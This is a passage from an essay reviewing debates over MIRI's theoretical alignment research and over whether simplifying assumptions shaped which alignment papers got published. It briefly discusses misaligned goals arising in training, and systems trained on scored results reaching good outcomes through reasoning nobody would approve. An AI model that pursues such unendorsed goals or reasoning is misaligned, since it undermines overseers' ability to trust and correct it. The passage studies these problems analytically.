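Soares replied that he wasn't predicting a specific disaster from, say, a poor theory of logical uncertainty. Any system that reasons about the physical world has to be uncertain about the results of computations it hasn't done, and developers who understand such reasoning are more likely to notice when it goes wrong. He compared the mistakes he feared to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision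 looked minor but has caused security holes ever since. He thought a careful team with a flawed design would more probably fail to build advanced AI at all, or see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in time, than cause a catastrophe. To argue that basic theory can find applications, he pointed to probability theory and Pearl's causal models, which both became useful in AI.

Christiano observed that logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning, so MIRI would eventually have to solve these too. He suggested working first on the problems the two approaches share. One commenter in the discussion thought Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. The commenter also noted that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had a machine learning background or favoured methods based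 on machine learning, and might share a blind spot.

Deep learning has since produced capable AI agents, which is the case where Dewey thought MIRI's theory was least likely to apply. Developers train these agents partly on human demonstrations and judgments, much as he hoped, and no laboratory is known to use logical induction to train them. But his hope depended on people approving the steps of a system's reasoning. In the Beam training described earlier, the developers scored results, and a system can reach a good result through reasoning that nobody would approve.

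The problem of goals that arise in training has also become more relevant, because developers now build the kind of system it concerns. Researchers can accept that the problem is central and still doubt that a theory of ideal reasoners will help with it. The 2025 debate on Altair's essay centered on much the same doubt. The theorem that general agents contain world models gives some support to each side. It makes precise part of MIRI's question about what it means to reason about the real world, but the proof uses an ordinary Markov decision process and the experiments used trained agents.

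### Whether the assumptions bought publication

The claim that convenient assumptions helped the papers get published is the hardest to test. The assumptions did make the theorems possible. The 2016 reduction from two players to one, for example, depends on θ being the human's only private information. The pattern continues in newer work. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a 2026 survey, found stronger formal guarantees for learning preferences than for many studies of social interaction and long-term change. Researchers who want a provable result therefore have a reason to assume that preferences don't change.

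Some researchers also openly chose problems for reasons other than difficulty. In 2018 Soares wrote that many people were selecting technical problems partly to strengthen the field and draw others into it. His account supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint, but the strategy is reasonable for anyone who expects newcomers to solve the harder problems later.

Dewey also noticed that mainstream researchers had taken up some of MIRI's topics, such as value specification and corrigibility, but showed little interest in its theory of ideal reasoners. He took this mainly as evidence that the theory was less promising, though he gave some weight to MIRI's isolation and writing style. Yet he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and that few philosophers had embraced it because of social dynamics and poor communication. If he was right about decision theory,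 a field's indifference is weak evidence about the worth of an idea.

Some papers that exposed the theories' assumptions were also accepted, which counts against the claim. Carey's 2018 paper on assistance games with wrong priors appeared at a conference on AI ethics, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published the critique of preferences by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in November 2024. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) addressed the problem of goals that arise in training. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* guessed that Yudkowsky saw the paper as making "demons", an older name for such goals, palatable enough to publish. If so, the paper changed how the problem was presented without leaving it out.

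MIRI's record is further evidence against the idea that simplification explains which theories were published. *Logical Induction* assumes away computing limits entirely, yet its full version was released only as a preprint. *Corrigibility* assumes very little and appeared only at a workshop. Simplifying a problem gave researchers something to prove, but reviewers still had to care about the simplified problem.
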